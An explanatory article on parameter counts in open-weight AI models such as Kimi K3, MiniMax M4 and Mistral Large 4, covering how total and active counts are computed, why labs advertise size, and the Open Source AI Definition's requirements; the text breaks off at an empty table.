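# Parameter counts, openness and disclosure in open-weight AI model releases

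## What is a parameter count, and what does it measure?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, even if its developer publishes nothing else. The parameters, also known as weights, are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The best-known open-weight models are large language models, which read and write text, and some can also read images. Labs such as China's Moonshot AI and DeepSeek publish theirs on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and data. They tend to state the number of parameters near the top of the announcement. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has about 2.8 trillion parameters.

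A user can estimate how much memory a model needs from its parameter count. The count is a poor guide to how much computation the model performs, and a worse one to how good the model is. Labs therefore give a second, much smaller number alongside it for most large recent models.

### Parameters, tokens and training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are often parts of words. A fixed vocabulary lists every token the model can use. Kimi K3's vocabulary has 163,840 entries, according to the published settings collected on the *Kimi K3* page of SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

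Labs measure training data in tokens, but the amount of text in a token depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the developers of a Korean model, reports that the tokenizers of global models use 1.2 to 1.9 times as many tokens as theirs for the same Korean text. Two labs that each report a trillion training tokens may therefore have used rather different amounts of text.

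Most parameters are in matrices, tables of numbers by which the model multiplies its inputs. A matrix that turns a list of 1,000 numbers into a list of 500 contains 500,000 parameters. Another matrix, the embedding table, gives each token in the vocabulary its own list of numbers. K3 has 163,840 tokens with 7,168 numbers each, so its embedding table contains about 1.17 billion parameters.

Training sets the values. At the start they are random. The model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token, and the training software computes a loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that really followed. The software then works out, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts them all slightly in the direction that lowers it. The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*, the technical report on K3's predecessor, gives the update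 for each weight matrix W as

W_new = W_old − η (O + λ W_old)

where O is the direction computed from the loss, η (the learning rate) sets the size of the step, and λ pulls the weights gently toward zero so that they don't grow without limit. Kimi K2's main training stage ran through 15.5 trillion tokens in this way. Later stages, on conversations and practical tasks, adjust the same numbers again.

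The lab fixes the number of parameters when it chooses the architecture. Training changes their values but not their number, so a half-trained model and a finished one have the same parameter count.

A user who downloads Kimi K3 from Hugging Face gets a folder of 118 files, 1.56 terabytes (TB) in all. Nearly all of that is in 96 weight files, most of them about 17 gigabytes (GB) each. The much smaller remaining files include a 7-kilobyte configuration file with the dimensions of the architecture, Python code that prepares text and images, a readme with benchmark results, and a 3-kilobyte license. The weight files contain arrays of numbers, and the user needs separate software, such as the open-source program vLLM, to load and run them.

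### How a mixture of experts works

A language model is a stack of layers; K3 has 93. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's list of numbers on its own. In a dense model every token passes through the whole of every layer. In a mixture of experts, the feed-forward part consists of many sub-networks, the experts, and each token passes through only a few. K3 uses this design in all its layers but one. Going by Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card and the settings that SemiAnalysis collected, one layer works like this:

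1. A token arrives as a list of 7,168 numbers, x.
2. The router, a small matrix with one row for each expert, multiplies x and produces 896 scores. A function squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1.
3. The software selects 16 experts on the basis of the scores and skips the other 880. It rescales the 16 scores so that they add up to one.
4. K3 compresses x to 3,584 numbers. Each selected expert transforms this shorter list.
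5. The layer multiplies each expert's output by that expert's score, adds up the results and expands the sum back to 7,168 numbers. Two further "shared" experts process every token at full width, and the layer adds their outputs too.

Leaving out some normalization, and writing D for the compression, U for the expansion, g for the rescaled scores, E for the selected experts and S for the shared ones, the result is

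y = U · (g₁E₁(Dx) + … + g₁₆E₁₆(Dx)) + S₁(x) + S₂(x)

The next layer has its own router and its own 896 experts. Across the 92 layers of this kind, a token passes through 1,472 of the 82,432 routed experts. Nobody assigns the experts subjects such as law or chemistry. The router and experts are trained together, and any division of labor is a by-product of that training. Engineers have to stop the router from sending most tokens to a few experts, and Moonshot AI does this by allocating tokens according to the distribution of the router's scores.

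Total parameters are all the learned numbers in a model. Active parameters are those used to process any one token. Many labs put both counts in a model's name. For example, *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of models, unrelated to Kimi K2, that includes 375B-A23B, which has 375 billion total parameters and 23 billion active parameters.

Kimi K3's parameter counts, 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active, follow fairly closely from its dimensions. Each routed expert consists of three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072, or about 33 million parameters. There are 896 routed experts in a layer, for 29.6 billion parameters, and 92 such layers, for 2.72 trillion. *Kimi K3*, Diogenes's notes on Moonshot's technical report, gives the model's total as 2.78 trillion, so the routed experts make up about 98% of it. Each token uses 16 routed experts in each of the 92 layers, or 48.6 billion parameters.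 The remaining 55 billion or so active parameters are in parts that process every token, chiefly attention and the shared experts.

In *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, a news story in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, Leung (2026) put the active parameters at approximately 50 billion, less than half the figure on the model card. The number probably came from multiplying 2.8 trillion by 16/896, which gives exactly 50 billion but treats the whole model as if it consisted of routed experts.

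### Why memory follows the total and computation follows the active count

A model's weights take up memory equal to the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight to give bytes. Labs usually train with about 16 bits per parameter, and K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would need 5.6 TB at that size. Moonshot AI publishes K3 mostly at four bits per parameter, a form of compression called quantization, which reduces the estimate to 1.4 TB.

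The actual download is 1.56 TB. K3's four-bit format adds an eight-bit scaling factor for every group of 32 weights, so each weight uses 4.25 bits and the 2.72 trillion routed parameters take up 1.45 TB. Moonshot AI left attention, the shared experts, the vision component and a few other parts uncompressed. These parts hold just under 60 billion parameters, which add about 0.11 TB at 16 bits each.

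Loading only the 104 billion active parameters is not enough, because the next token will need different ones. If the router spreads tokens evenly, the chance that a given expert in a given layer is not used for one token is 55/56. For 256 tokens, it is (55/56)²⁵⁶, or about 1%. A server that handles a few hundred tokens from many users at once therefore uses practically every expert at every step. A single user at home could keep the experts on a disk and load them as the router selects them, but the routed experts for one token take up about 26 GB. A fast drive that reads 7 GB a second would need almost four seconds per token if none of them were already in memory.

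So the whole model has to sit in fast memory, and an accelerator chip with 288 GB would hold less than a fifth of K3. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends at least 64 accelerators, a figure that reflects communication speed between chips as well as memory capacity.

The computation per token depends on how many weights the model uses for that token. When the model multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or two floating-point operations (FLOP). Weights in experts that the router skips require no operations. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it needs about 2 × 104 billion = 208 billion FLOP per token. A dense model with 2.8 trillion parameters would need 5.6 trillion, or 27 times as much. The standard estimate of training compute uses the same reasoning with a larger multiplier.

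The rule omits attention, which compares each token with earlier ones. In a long document, attention can take as much computation as multiplying by the weights, or more, so the active count is a good measure for short texts but can mislead badly for long ones. The Kimi Team calculated that with 128,000 tokens of text, doubling the number of attention heads (the units that do the comparing) from 64 to 128 would raise the computation by 83%, with the number of experts unchanged. DeepSeek's V4-Pro activates 49 billion parameters per token, up from 37 billion in its predecessor V3.2, yet at a context of a million tokens it needs only 27% as much computation per token, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro* page.

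Labs have a strong reason to increase total parameters faster than active ones. In small-scale experiments, the Kimi Team held the active parameters fixed and increased the total number of experts, and the loss fell each time. To reach the same loss, a model with a ratio of total to active experts of 8 needed 1.69 times as much training compute as one with a ratio of 48, and a model with a ratio of 32 needed 1.15 times as much. Kimi K2, which followed DeepSeek-V3's design, therefore had 54% more total parameters than that model and 13% fewer active ones. K3 has raised the ratio of total to active experts further, to 56.

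The gains shrink as the ratio rises, and the Kimi Team notes that the infrastructure becomes harder to manage. Still, the total is now the number that a lab can raise with the least extra computation. A dense model of 2020 with ten times the parameters of another needed ten times the computation per token, but a tenfold difference in total parameters between two mixture-of-experts models does not imply a similar difference in computation. Comparing the headline size of a dense model with that of a mixture-of-experts model is close to meaningless.

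### How two counts of one model can differ

Anyone with the weight files can count the parameters. Each file begins with a header that lists its arrays and their dimensions. Multiplying the dimensions of each array and adding the products gives the count. Hugging Face calculates the figures on its model pages the same way, according to the creator of *vacuum-16t*, a model made entirely of zeros and uploaded as a prank. Its headers list 3,841 matrices of 65,536 by 65,536 and one other array, for a total of 16.5 trillion parameters, and the site displayed that size. The upload took less than a megabyte of traffic because identical blocks of data are sent only once. Another user then uploaded *leviathan-19t*, also all zeros, with 19.0 trillion parameters.

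The difficulty in counting a real model's parameters is deciding which ones to include. Some researchers leave out the embedding table, since looking up one row takes almost no computation. This changes little for K3, but in a small model the table can be a large share of the total. The K2-Horizon family includes a 0.9-billion-parameter model for phones, and its developers cut the vocabulary from the 250,624 tokens used in the larger models to 64,256. Assuming a plausible width of 1,024 numbers per token, the larger vocabulary would need 257 million parameters, more than a quarter of the model, while the smaller one needs 66 million.

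The same question applies to components for images. K3's vision encoder, which converts pictures into a form the language model can process, has 401 million parameters. That is too few to affect a total rounded to 2.8 trillion, but an encoder of that size would noticeably change the total for a model with two or three billion parameters.

A parameter count can also include auxiliary modules, which speed up text generation by guessing several tokens ahead so that the main model can check them together. The model card for the April 2026 preview of DeepSeek V4-Pro gave 1.6 trillion parameters. The card for the finished August version gives 1.7 trillion, and DeepSeek describes that version as the same structure with such a module attached. The module probably explains the difference, but SemiAnalysis lists both totals without a breakdown that would confirm it. Rounding may have made the difference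 look larger, since 1.64 and 1.66 trillion would appear as 1.6 and 1.7. The routed experts in a single V4-Pro layer hold about 25 billion parameters, so one extra layer of that kind could be enough to change the rounded figure.

Low-precision storage can cause a much bigger error. Software usually packs two four-bit weights into one byte, as a contributor explains in the Hugging Face forum thread *Parameter Count & Shape Discrepancies in 4-bit vs. Higher bit LLM models*. A program that counts each byte as one parameter reports about half the true number. For K3, it would report 1.4 trillion.

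This matters when someone ranks models by size or divides one lab's parameter count by another's. A user who wants to know whether a model fits on a machine can check the download size instead.

### Size and capability

For a few years around 2020, bigger models were so reliably better that the parameter count served as a rough measure of quality. A 2022 DeepMind paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues did much to end that use. The researchers trained more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text to find out how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and data. They concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter, and that the largest models of the day had far too many parameters for the amount of data they were trained on. As a test, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.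 It used about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Chinchilla scored 67.5% and Gopher 60%.

The 20-to-1 ratio came from dense models and doesn't apply neatly to mixture-of-experts models. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which is 15 per total parameter and about 475 per active parameter, so it falls below the ratio by the first count and far above it by the second. The broader finding, that the amount of training data matters as much as the parameter count, has held up.

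Newer evidence lets one look at total and active parameters separately. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, built a test (KINA for short) of 899 difficult questions from 261 academic fields, with ten options each, so that guessing earns 10%. They ran 42 models on it. These are some of their results for two generations of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba:

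| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | KINA score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 4B | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30B | 3B | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32B | 32B | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235B | 22B | 29.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 4B | 28.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | 9B | 30.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35B | 3B | 35.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 27B | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122B | 10B | 38.9 |
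| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397B | 17B | 43.0 |

Jin and colleagues warn that the test cannot reliably separate models less than about two points apart. Within a generation, size clearly affects scores, and active and inactive parameters both contribute. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B activates slightly fewer parameters than Qwen3.5-4B but beats it by seven points, so the inactive experts help. But Qwen3.5-27B, a dense model, beats the 35B model by four points although it has fewer parameters in total, and it scores level with a mixture-of-experts model more than four times its size. The older generation shows the same pattern on a smaller scale.

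Size is not a reliable way to rank models from different generations. Qwen3.5-9B scores about the same as Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 26 times as many parameters, and Llama-3.1-405B, a dense model Meta released in 2024 that scored 29.6%. Jin and colleagues fitted a line to the dense models in each family and found that a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of 7.6 points in Qwen3 and 14.8 in Qwen3.5. They think better training data and methods account for much of the change, though they cannot rule out differences in the later training stages. The gain looks smaller among the largest Qwen3.5 models, where going from 122 to 397 billion total parameters added four points, or about eight per tenfold increase. This is weak evidence of a ceiling because it compares only two models, and their active parameter counts also differ.

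KINA tests knowledge, where one would expect size to help most. DeepSeek published scores on a wider range of tests for three of its models as they were before their final training stages. The newer V4-Flash, with 284 billion total parameters and 13 billion active, outscored the older V3.2, with 671 billion and 37 billion, on 17 of 24 benchmarks. DeepSeek ran these tests itself and many of the gaps are small, but V4-Flash has well under half of V3.2's parameters, whether one counts total or active parameters.

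V4-Flash and V4-Pro make a cleaner comparison, since they belong to the same generation and DeepSeek trained each on more than 32 trillion tokens. V4-Pro has nearly six times the total parameters and almost four times the active ones. It scored 55.2% on a test of short factual questions, compared with 30.1% for V4-Flash. The scores were much closer on grade-school math problems (92.6% and 90.8%) and on a reading test that requires some arithmetic (88.7% and 88.6%). Some of these easier tests leave little room for improvement, so they understate V4-Pro's advantage. Even so, the extra parameters seem to have mostly improved the model's recall of facts.

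In the finished models, the amount of reasoning before an answer can matter more than size. On problems from a February 2026 math tournament, V4-Pro scored 31.7% when it answered directly, while the smaller V4-Flash scored 94.8% at its maximum reasoning effort.

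## How are parameter counts used when open-weight models are announced?

Labs publicized the size of their language models well before any of the largest ones were open. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020, it said the model had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier dense language model. OpenAI never released the weights. In January 2021, Google researchers published a paper with "Trillion Parameter Models" in its title, describing Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters. That June, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion. Both models had about ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, but Switch Transformer sent each token through only one expert in each mixture-of-experts layer, so it did far less computation per token than a dense model of the same size.

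Since 2024, competition over size has been mostly among downloadable models. The table lists some of the main steps, with GPT-3 and Switch for comparison.

| Model | Announced | Total parameters | Active parameters | How the developer presented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175B | 175B | "10x more than any previous non-sparse language model" |
| Switch Transformer | January 2021 | 1.6T | not given | "Scaling to Trillion Parameter Models" |
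| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405B | 405B | "world's largest and most capable openly available foundation model" |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671B | 37B | "671B total parameters with 37B activated for each token" |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1T | 32B | "32 billion activated parameters and 1 trillion total parameters" |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6T | 49B | Emphasis on cheaper processing of long texts |
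| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8T | 104B (not given at launch) | "the world's first open 3T-class model" |

Total parameters rose sixteenfold from GPT-3 to Kimi K3, while active parameters fell by about 40%. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released two years before K3, still has the most active parameters of any model in the table.

### The Kimi K3 launch

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. In the first paragraph of its launch post, the company gave the model's total as 2.8 trillion parameters and called K3 the first open "3T-class" model. The term is the company's own, and K3's more exact total of 2.78 trillion is 7% short of three trillion. Later in the post, the company wrote that Kimi models had "set the upper bound of open-model sizes" for nine of the past twelve months.

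The dates fit the claim, since Kimi K2 came out in July 2025 and DeepSeek V4-Pro overtook it the following April. But the claim leaves out Switch Transformer, a larger model than K2 whose weights Google had published years earlier for anyone to download. People who compare chatbots have good reason to ignore Switch, because it was a research model that learned to fill in gaps in text.

Moonshot AI wrote that K3's overall performance trailed that of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest closed models at the time. It said that K3 selects 16 of 896 experts but did not give the active parameter count. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the active parameter count, training data and license as undisclosed, and gave an estimate of 50 billion active parameters. When Moonshot AI published the weights and a technical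 report on July 27, the count turned out to be 104 billion.

So for eleven days the available estimate was less than half the true active parameter count. It made K3 appear to need about as much computation per token as V4-Pro, though K3 activates more than twice as many parameters. K3's price might have raised doubts about the estimate. Moonshot AI charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts this with R1, DeepSeek's January 2025 model, which had a reputation for being cheap. But a price includes the lab's margin, so nobody could have worked out the active count from it.

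Nobody outside Moonshot AI could check the total during those eleven days either. At launch, K3 was available only through the company's own apps and programming interface, and it would become the world's largest open-weight model only once its weights were released. Three days after the launch, Alibaba also introduced a model before releasing its weights, offering a preview of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max and promising the weights for later.

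### How the record spread

News coverage mostly reported the record as fact. The headline of AsiaOne's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) does not attribute the claim to Moonshot AI, although the article's first sentence does.

*参数规模达2.8万亿，全球最大规模开源模型发布* (2026), a story in the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily*, called K3 the world's largest open-source model and a new step in the development of China's AI. A Moonshot AI representative told the paper that more parameters raise the limit on what a model can do. Comparing parameters to connections in the brain, the representative said that nearly three trillion of them would let the model know more, think more deeply and answer more accurately. Cui (2026), in *2.8万亿！全球参数最大的开源模型发布*, a story for the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, used almost the same sentences, so both papers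 were probably working from the company's text. But Cui added that the K3 team had not simply set out to increase the parameter count.

DeepSeek's comparison of V4-Pro and V4-Flash supports the claim about knowledge better than the claim about deeper thinking, because the larger model's main advantage was in recalling facts.

Beijing's city government also repeated the claim that K3 was the largest open model, in Beijing Fabu's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), nine days before the weights came out. After the release, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a story by the state news agency Xinhua carried by Guangming Online, called K3 the largest open-weight model to date. It also linked China's open models to the country's proposals for global AI governance, including 5,000 training places for people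 from developing countries. Moonshot AI had reported that K3's design and training methods made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability, but Xinhua wrote that efficiency had increased "by 250 percent", which would make it 3.5 times as high.

### MiniMax M4

On July 8, *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the Chinese company MiniMax was planning a model with 2.7 trillion parameters. The model, called M3 Pro internally and described by two people familiar with the project, would be China's largest and more than six times the size of MiniMax's flagship M3. MiniMax planned to make it open, possibly as early as the third quarter. K3 launched eight days after the article and took the size record before MiniMax had a model to show.

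After K3 came out, 2.7 trillion parameters was no longer a record. On an August 26 results call, MiniMax said it expected M3 Pro to reach about three trillion, according to *National Business Daily*'s *MiniMax：未来MiniMax M3 Pro的参数规模预计提升至约3T* (2026). That would have put it ahead again. But the third quarter ended without M3 Pro, and in October MiniMax released a much smaller model, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026).

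The large model appeared on December 3 as MiniMax M4. It is presumably M3 Pro under a new name, since its total is 2.74 trillion parameters, just over 1% below K3's. In the opening of its launch post, MiniMax (2026) gave both that total and the active count of 66 billion, and called M4 "the most intelligent model we have ever trained". Six months earlier, the title of MiniMax's M3 announcement had mentioned coding, long context and the ability to handle images. M3 has 428 billion parameters, which was not especially large for mid-2026. Labs are more likely to lead with a model's size when it is large.

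Like K3, M4 was announced before its weights were released. According to TrustList's *MiniMax M4* (2026), an entry in a software directory, MiniMax intends to publish the weights after internal and outside safety evaluations, which it hoped to finish within weeks. MiniMax's shares rose by as much as 48% after the announcement, according to Caixin's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026), whose headline leads with the parameter count. The company had also announced benchmark results, low prices and support for Chinese chips, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise was due to the model's size.

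### Mistral Large 4

*Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the public demanded a big model from the French company Mistral before it had announced one. In June 2026, people on social media invented a Mistral model called "Le Chaton Fat" (roughly, "the fat kitten"), with fake benchmark charts and, in some versions, more than 30 trillion parameters. Mistral's chief executive joined in. The company previewed Large 4 on October 6 with the nickname "Le Chonk", internet slang for a very fat cat, and executives confirmed that the name was a nod to the people who had been hoping for a huge model.

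Mistral Large 4 has one trillion parameters, a size that Kimi K2 had reached fifteen months earlier. That is well above the 675 billion of Large 3, but the number of active parameters rose only from 41 to 49 billion. Mistral also stressed that it trained the model on just 4,000 GPUs, far fewer than the big American labs have.

When Mistral released the weights in late October, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the active count as 52 billion. Mistral's continued training in the meantime would not have changed the count. The two figures may include different components, or the earlier one may have been an approximation.

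### Why labs advertise size

A parameter count is a single number, so even readers who know nothing about AI can see which of two is bigger. Benchmark scores are harder to compare. Moonshot AI attached a long list of notes to the scores in its K3 launch post, explaining which agent software each model used, how much each one reasoned and which results came from other organizations. On one coding benchmark, it ran K3 with its own software and noted that the official leaderboard used a different program.

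Parameter count is also among the few claims in an announcement that outsiders can fully check once they have the weight files, so a lab that exaggerated it would be embarrassed within hours of releasing them. But during the days when K3 and M4 got most of their publicity, readers had to rely on the companies' figures.

People take a large model as a sign that its developer has a lot of computing power. This matters most for Chinese labs, because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that SemiAnalysis called Chinese labs "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier" about a week before K3 appeared. The launch raised doubts about whether the restrictions were working. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel thought that talent and good research had made up for much of the shortage,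 and added that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad.

However, the total parameter count is only a crude sign of computing power, since extra experts add little computation per token. A developer with enough chips to train a model also may not have enough to serve it. Moonshot AI had to stop accepting new subscribers after the K3 launch because it was short of compute, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter's summary of the report released with the weights.

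### Do open models need to be larger?

Moonshot AI also has a technical argument for size, set out in the same newsletter. A lab can spend compute on a bigger model and more data, and can also spend it later on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), longer reasoning and agents that work for hours. Developers of open models had made fast progress with the later stages, but most of their models remained at around one trillion parameters. Moonshot argues that if everyone keeps applying better training methods to base models of similar size, open models will end up close to one another while the best closed models pull further ahead.

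DeepSeek had already reached 1.6 trillion parameters in April, so "stuck" is a fair description of most open models but not of the largest. Total parameter count is also an odd measure of the problem, because pretraining compute depends on the active parameter count and the amount of data. K3's active count is more than three times K2's, which is better evidence that Moonshot AI acted on its own argument than the 2.8 trillion total is, but the launch post doesn't give the active count.

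Results from a competitor, Amazon, give some support to the argument. As of early December 2026, K3 and its successor K3.1 Pro are tied as the largest open-weight models, excluding the all-zero files that pranksters have uploaded. When Amazon launched its 1.1-trillion-parameter model Ergo on December 1, it compared Ergo with K3.1 Pro and six other open-weight models. Amazon (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro had the best open-weight score on eight of nine public benchmarks, while Ergo won the ninth and all three of Amazon's internal tests.

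K3.1 Pro has exactly as many parameters as K3 but is far better. Moonshot AI introduced it on its Kimi blog as "our most capable 3T-class open-weight model", so the "3T-class" label from July has become a kind of product category. The company explained there that K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more compute spent on the later stages of training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face lists 2.8 trillion parameters. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well agents complete tasks on a computer's command line, K3 scored 21% and Mistral Large 4, with about a third as many parameters, scored 41%, according to a chart from Mistral. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% in Moonshot AI's tests and 63.3% in Amazon's. These organizations didn't all test in the same way, and Amazon measured only 30.1% for Mistral Large 4, but such differences are unlikely to account for the gap of more than forty points between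 K3 and K3.1 Pro.

Moonshot AI could reply that the later stages of training achieve more when the base model is large, and that may well be true. To find out, a lab would have to give the same later training to base models of one trillion and three trillion parameters, which would be very expensive. The evidence so far is compatible with size being useful, but it gives no reason to think that the largest open model will be the best in any given month. K3 was the largest in October, and it was well behind Mistral's model on Terminal-Bench.

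Larger models also need more hardware to run. The Decoder, citing SemiAnalysis, reported that K3 does not fit on one Nvidia DGX B200 server even at four bits per parameter. Mistral, by contrast, offers a compressed version of Large 4 that runs on four chips.

### Labs that put other numbers first

Amazon called Ergo "fast" and "cost-effective" in the title of its announcement. It reported that Ergo took 14.3 minutes and cost $1.41 per task on its internal software engineering test, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for K3.1 Pro. Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*, puts the active parameter count at 55 billion, about half of K3's, and identifies speed as the selling point. Amazon sells computing services and makes its own chips, so it has an obvious interest in emphasizing speed.

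Other developers present a small active parameter count as the achievement. The *K2-Horizon* report stresses that one of its models activates only 4 billion of its 36 billion parameters and still matches or beats some dense models that activate eight times as many. It also points out that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which scored higher on two of the benchmarks, has about 15 times as many parameters in total and activates about 14 times as many per token.

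A comparison like this is more informative than a bare total because it relates a result to the computation needed to produce it. But active counts are no better than totals as a measure of quality. Nemotron 3 Ultra and Ergo both activate 55 billion parameters per token, but Nemotron scored 4.1% on Amazon's software engineering test and Ergo scored 65.4%.

OpenAI withheld the size of GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety. The leading closed labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish no parameter counts for their current flagship models. A lab such as Moonshot AI can therefore claim that its model is the largest open one, but it can't claim that it is the largest model overall. Moonshot AI's case for scale is also incomplete, because it wants open models to catch up with closed ones in pre-training and outsiders don't know how large the closed ones are.

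## What does it mean to call a model open?

Moonshot AI calls Kimi K3, a 1.56-terabyte download, an open-weight model, which is accurate. The *People's Daily* and Beijing's city government called it open source, but it doesn't meet the best-known definition of open-source AI.

Someone who calls a model open may be claiming any of four things:

1. Anyone can download the weights.
2. The license lets anyone use, change and pass on what the developer has published.
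3. The developer has published the training data and the training code.
4. The developer has explained how it built and tested the model.

A release can do any one of these without the rest. In 2024, Mistral let anyone download the weights of its Large 2 model, but the license allowed only research and non-commercial use. A license covers only what the developer publishes, so a lab can also release the code for running a model under a very permissive license and keep the weights to itself. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) describes a member of r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run models on their own machines, who shared a dataset for training a smaller model but did not share such a model. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, the sources of its training text and the number of tokens, but the company never released the weights.

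An explanation of how a lab made its model is a matter of transparency, and researchers score labs on it separately.

### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit, has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998. That definition requires developers to publish their source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. The organization's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says nobody had a clear idea of what the equivalent was for an AI system. The organization consulted more than 100 people from 27 countries, according to its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), and its board approved version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition in October 2024.

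The Open Source Initiative took over four freedoms from the free software movement. Anyone must be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes. To make this possible, the developer has to provide three things:

1. **Data information.** This is a description of the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". It must cover all the data, including any that the developer can't share: where it came from, what it contains, and how the developer obtained, selected, labeled and filtered it. The developer must also list all the publicly available data and all the data that others can get from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to find it.
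2. **Code.** The developer must publish the complete source code for training and running the system, under a license that the Initiative has approved. This includes the code that processed and filtered the data, and the settings of the training runs.
3. **Parameters.** The developer must publish the weights under terms that the Initiative has approved.

The definition uses "terms" for the weights but "licenses" for the code because it is unclear whether copyright protects weights. If it doesn't, the weights may be free to use without a license. The Initiative still wants the developer to state explicitly that everyone may use them. A developer may also require anyone who publishes a modified version to do so under the same terms, as some software licenses do.

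The Open Source Initiative's demand for training code is stricter than its rules for ordinary software, which let a programmer use a proprietary compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run). Compilers are standardized, so another one will usually work, but training code is not, and without it nobody else can repeat or vary what the developer did.

The same rules apply when a lab releases only weights. Under the definition, "open source weights" must come with the data information and the code that produced them. Weights released alone under a permissive license therefore don't qualify, even though the license lets anyone use, modify and share them.

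While the Open Source Initiative was developing the definition, volunteers tested it on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, all much smaller than the largest current models. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licenses. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had unsuitable terms, or both. The Initiative stresses that these results were not certifications and that it will not review individual models, so labs that call a model open source decide for themselves whether it meets the definition.

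### The dispute over training data

Critics of the definition mostly object that a developer can meet it without publishing the training data. Open Future, a European think tank, sets out their case in *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024). It accepts that training data isn't exactly equivalent to source code, but points out that the term "open source" can only apply to AI by analogy, and that training data is the part of an AI system that most resembles a source. Advocates of open data say that leaving it out of the definition shows developers they can have the label and keep the data closed. They also expect that a stricter rule would persuade more developers to share their data.

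Other critics want full access to the training data so that outsiders can reproduce a model and check its security. Someone who has the text can search it for benchmark answers, or for passages that an attacker planted to make the model misbehave. A description of the data's sources and filtering methods won't reveal either.

The Initiative replies mainly with legal arguments. Patients may agree to let developers train a medical model on their records without agreeing to publication. EU copyright law allows developers to train on copyrighted works in some circumstances but doesn't give them the right to redistribute those works. The rules also differ between countries. In Italy, for example, the state controls the use of images of Michelangelo's *David*. Any very large dataset will also contain some copyrighted material by accident, and the Initiative argues that a model shouldn't lose its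 open-source status when someone finds it. If the definition required publication of all training data, open-source developers would be limited to a small stock of open data while closed labs trained on everything else.

The Initiative adds that people can do a lot to modify a model without its original data. With the code and a good description of the data, a hospital could build a dataset of the same structure from its own patients' records. Another developer could leave out the data that cannot be shared and train a new model on the rest. The volunteers who worked on the definition thought the code for processing data and training was more useful for modifying a system than the data. They were model developers, though, and Open Future notes that people from other fields, such as open data and open culture, saw the question differently.

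The legal argument is convincing for patient records. It doesn't justify withholding data that a developer is free to share, and on this point the Initiative's own documents don't quite agree. Its answers to frequently asked questions divide training data into four classes:

| Class of data | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
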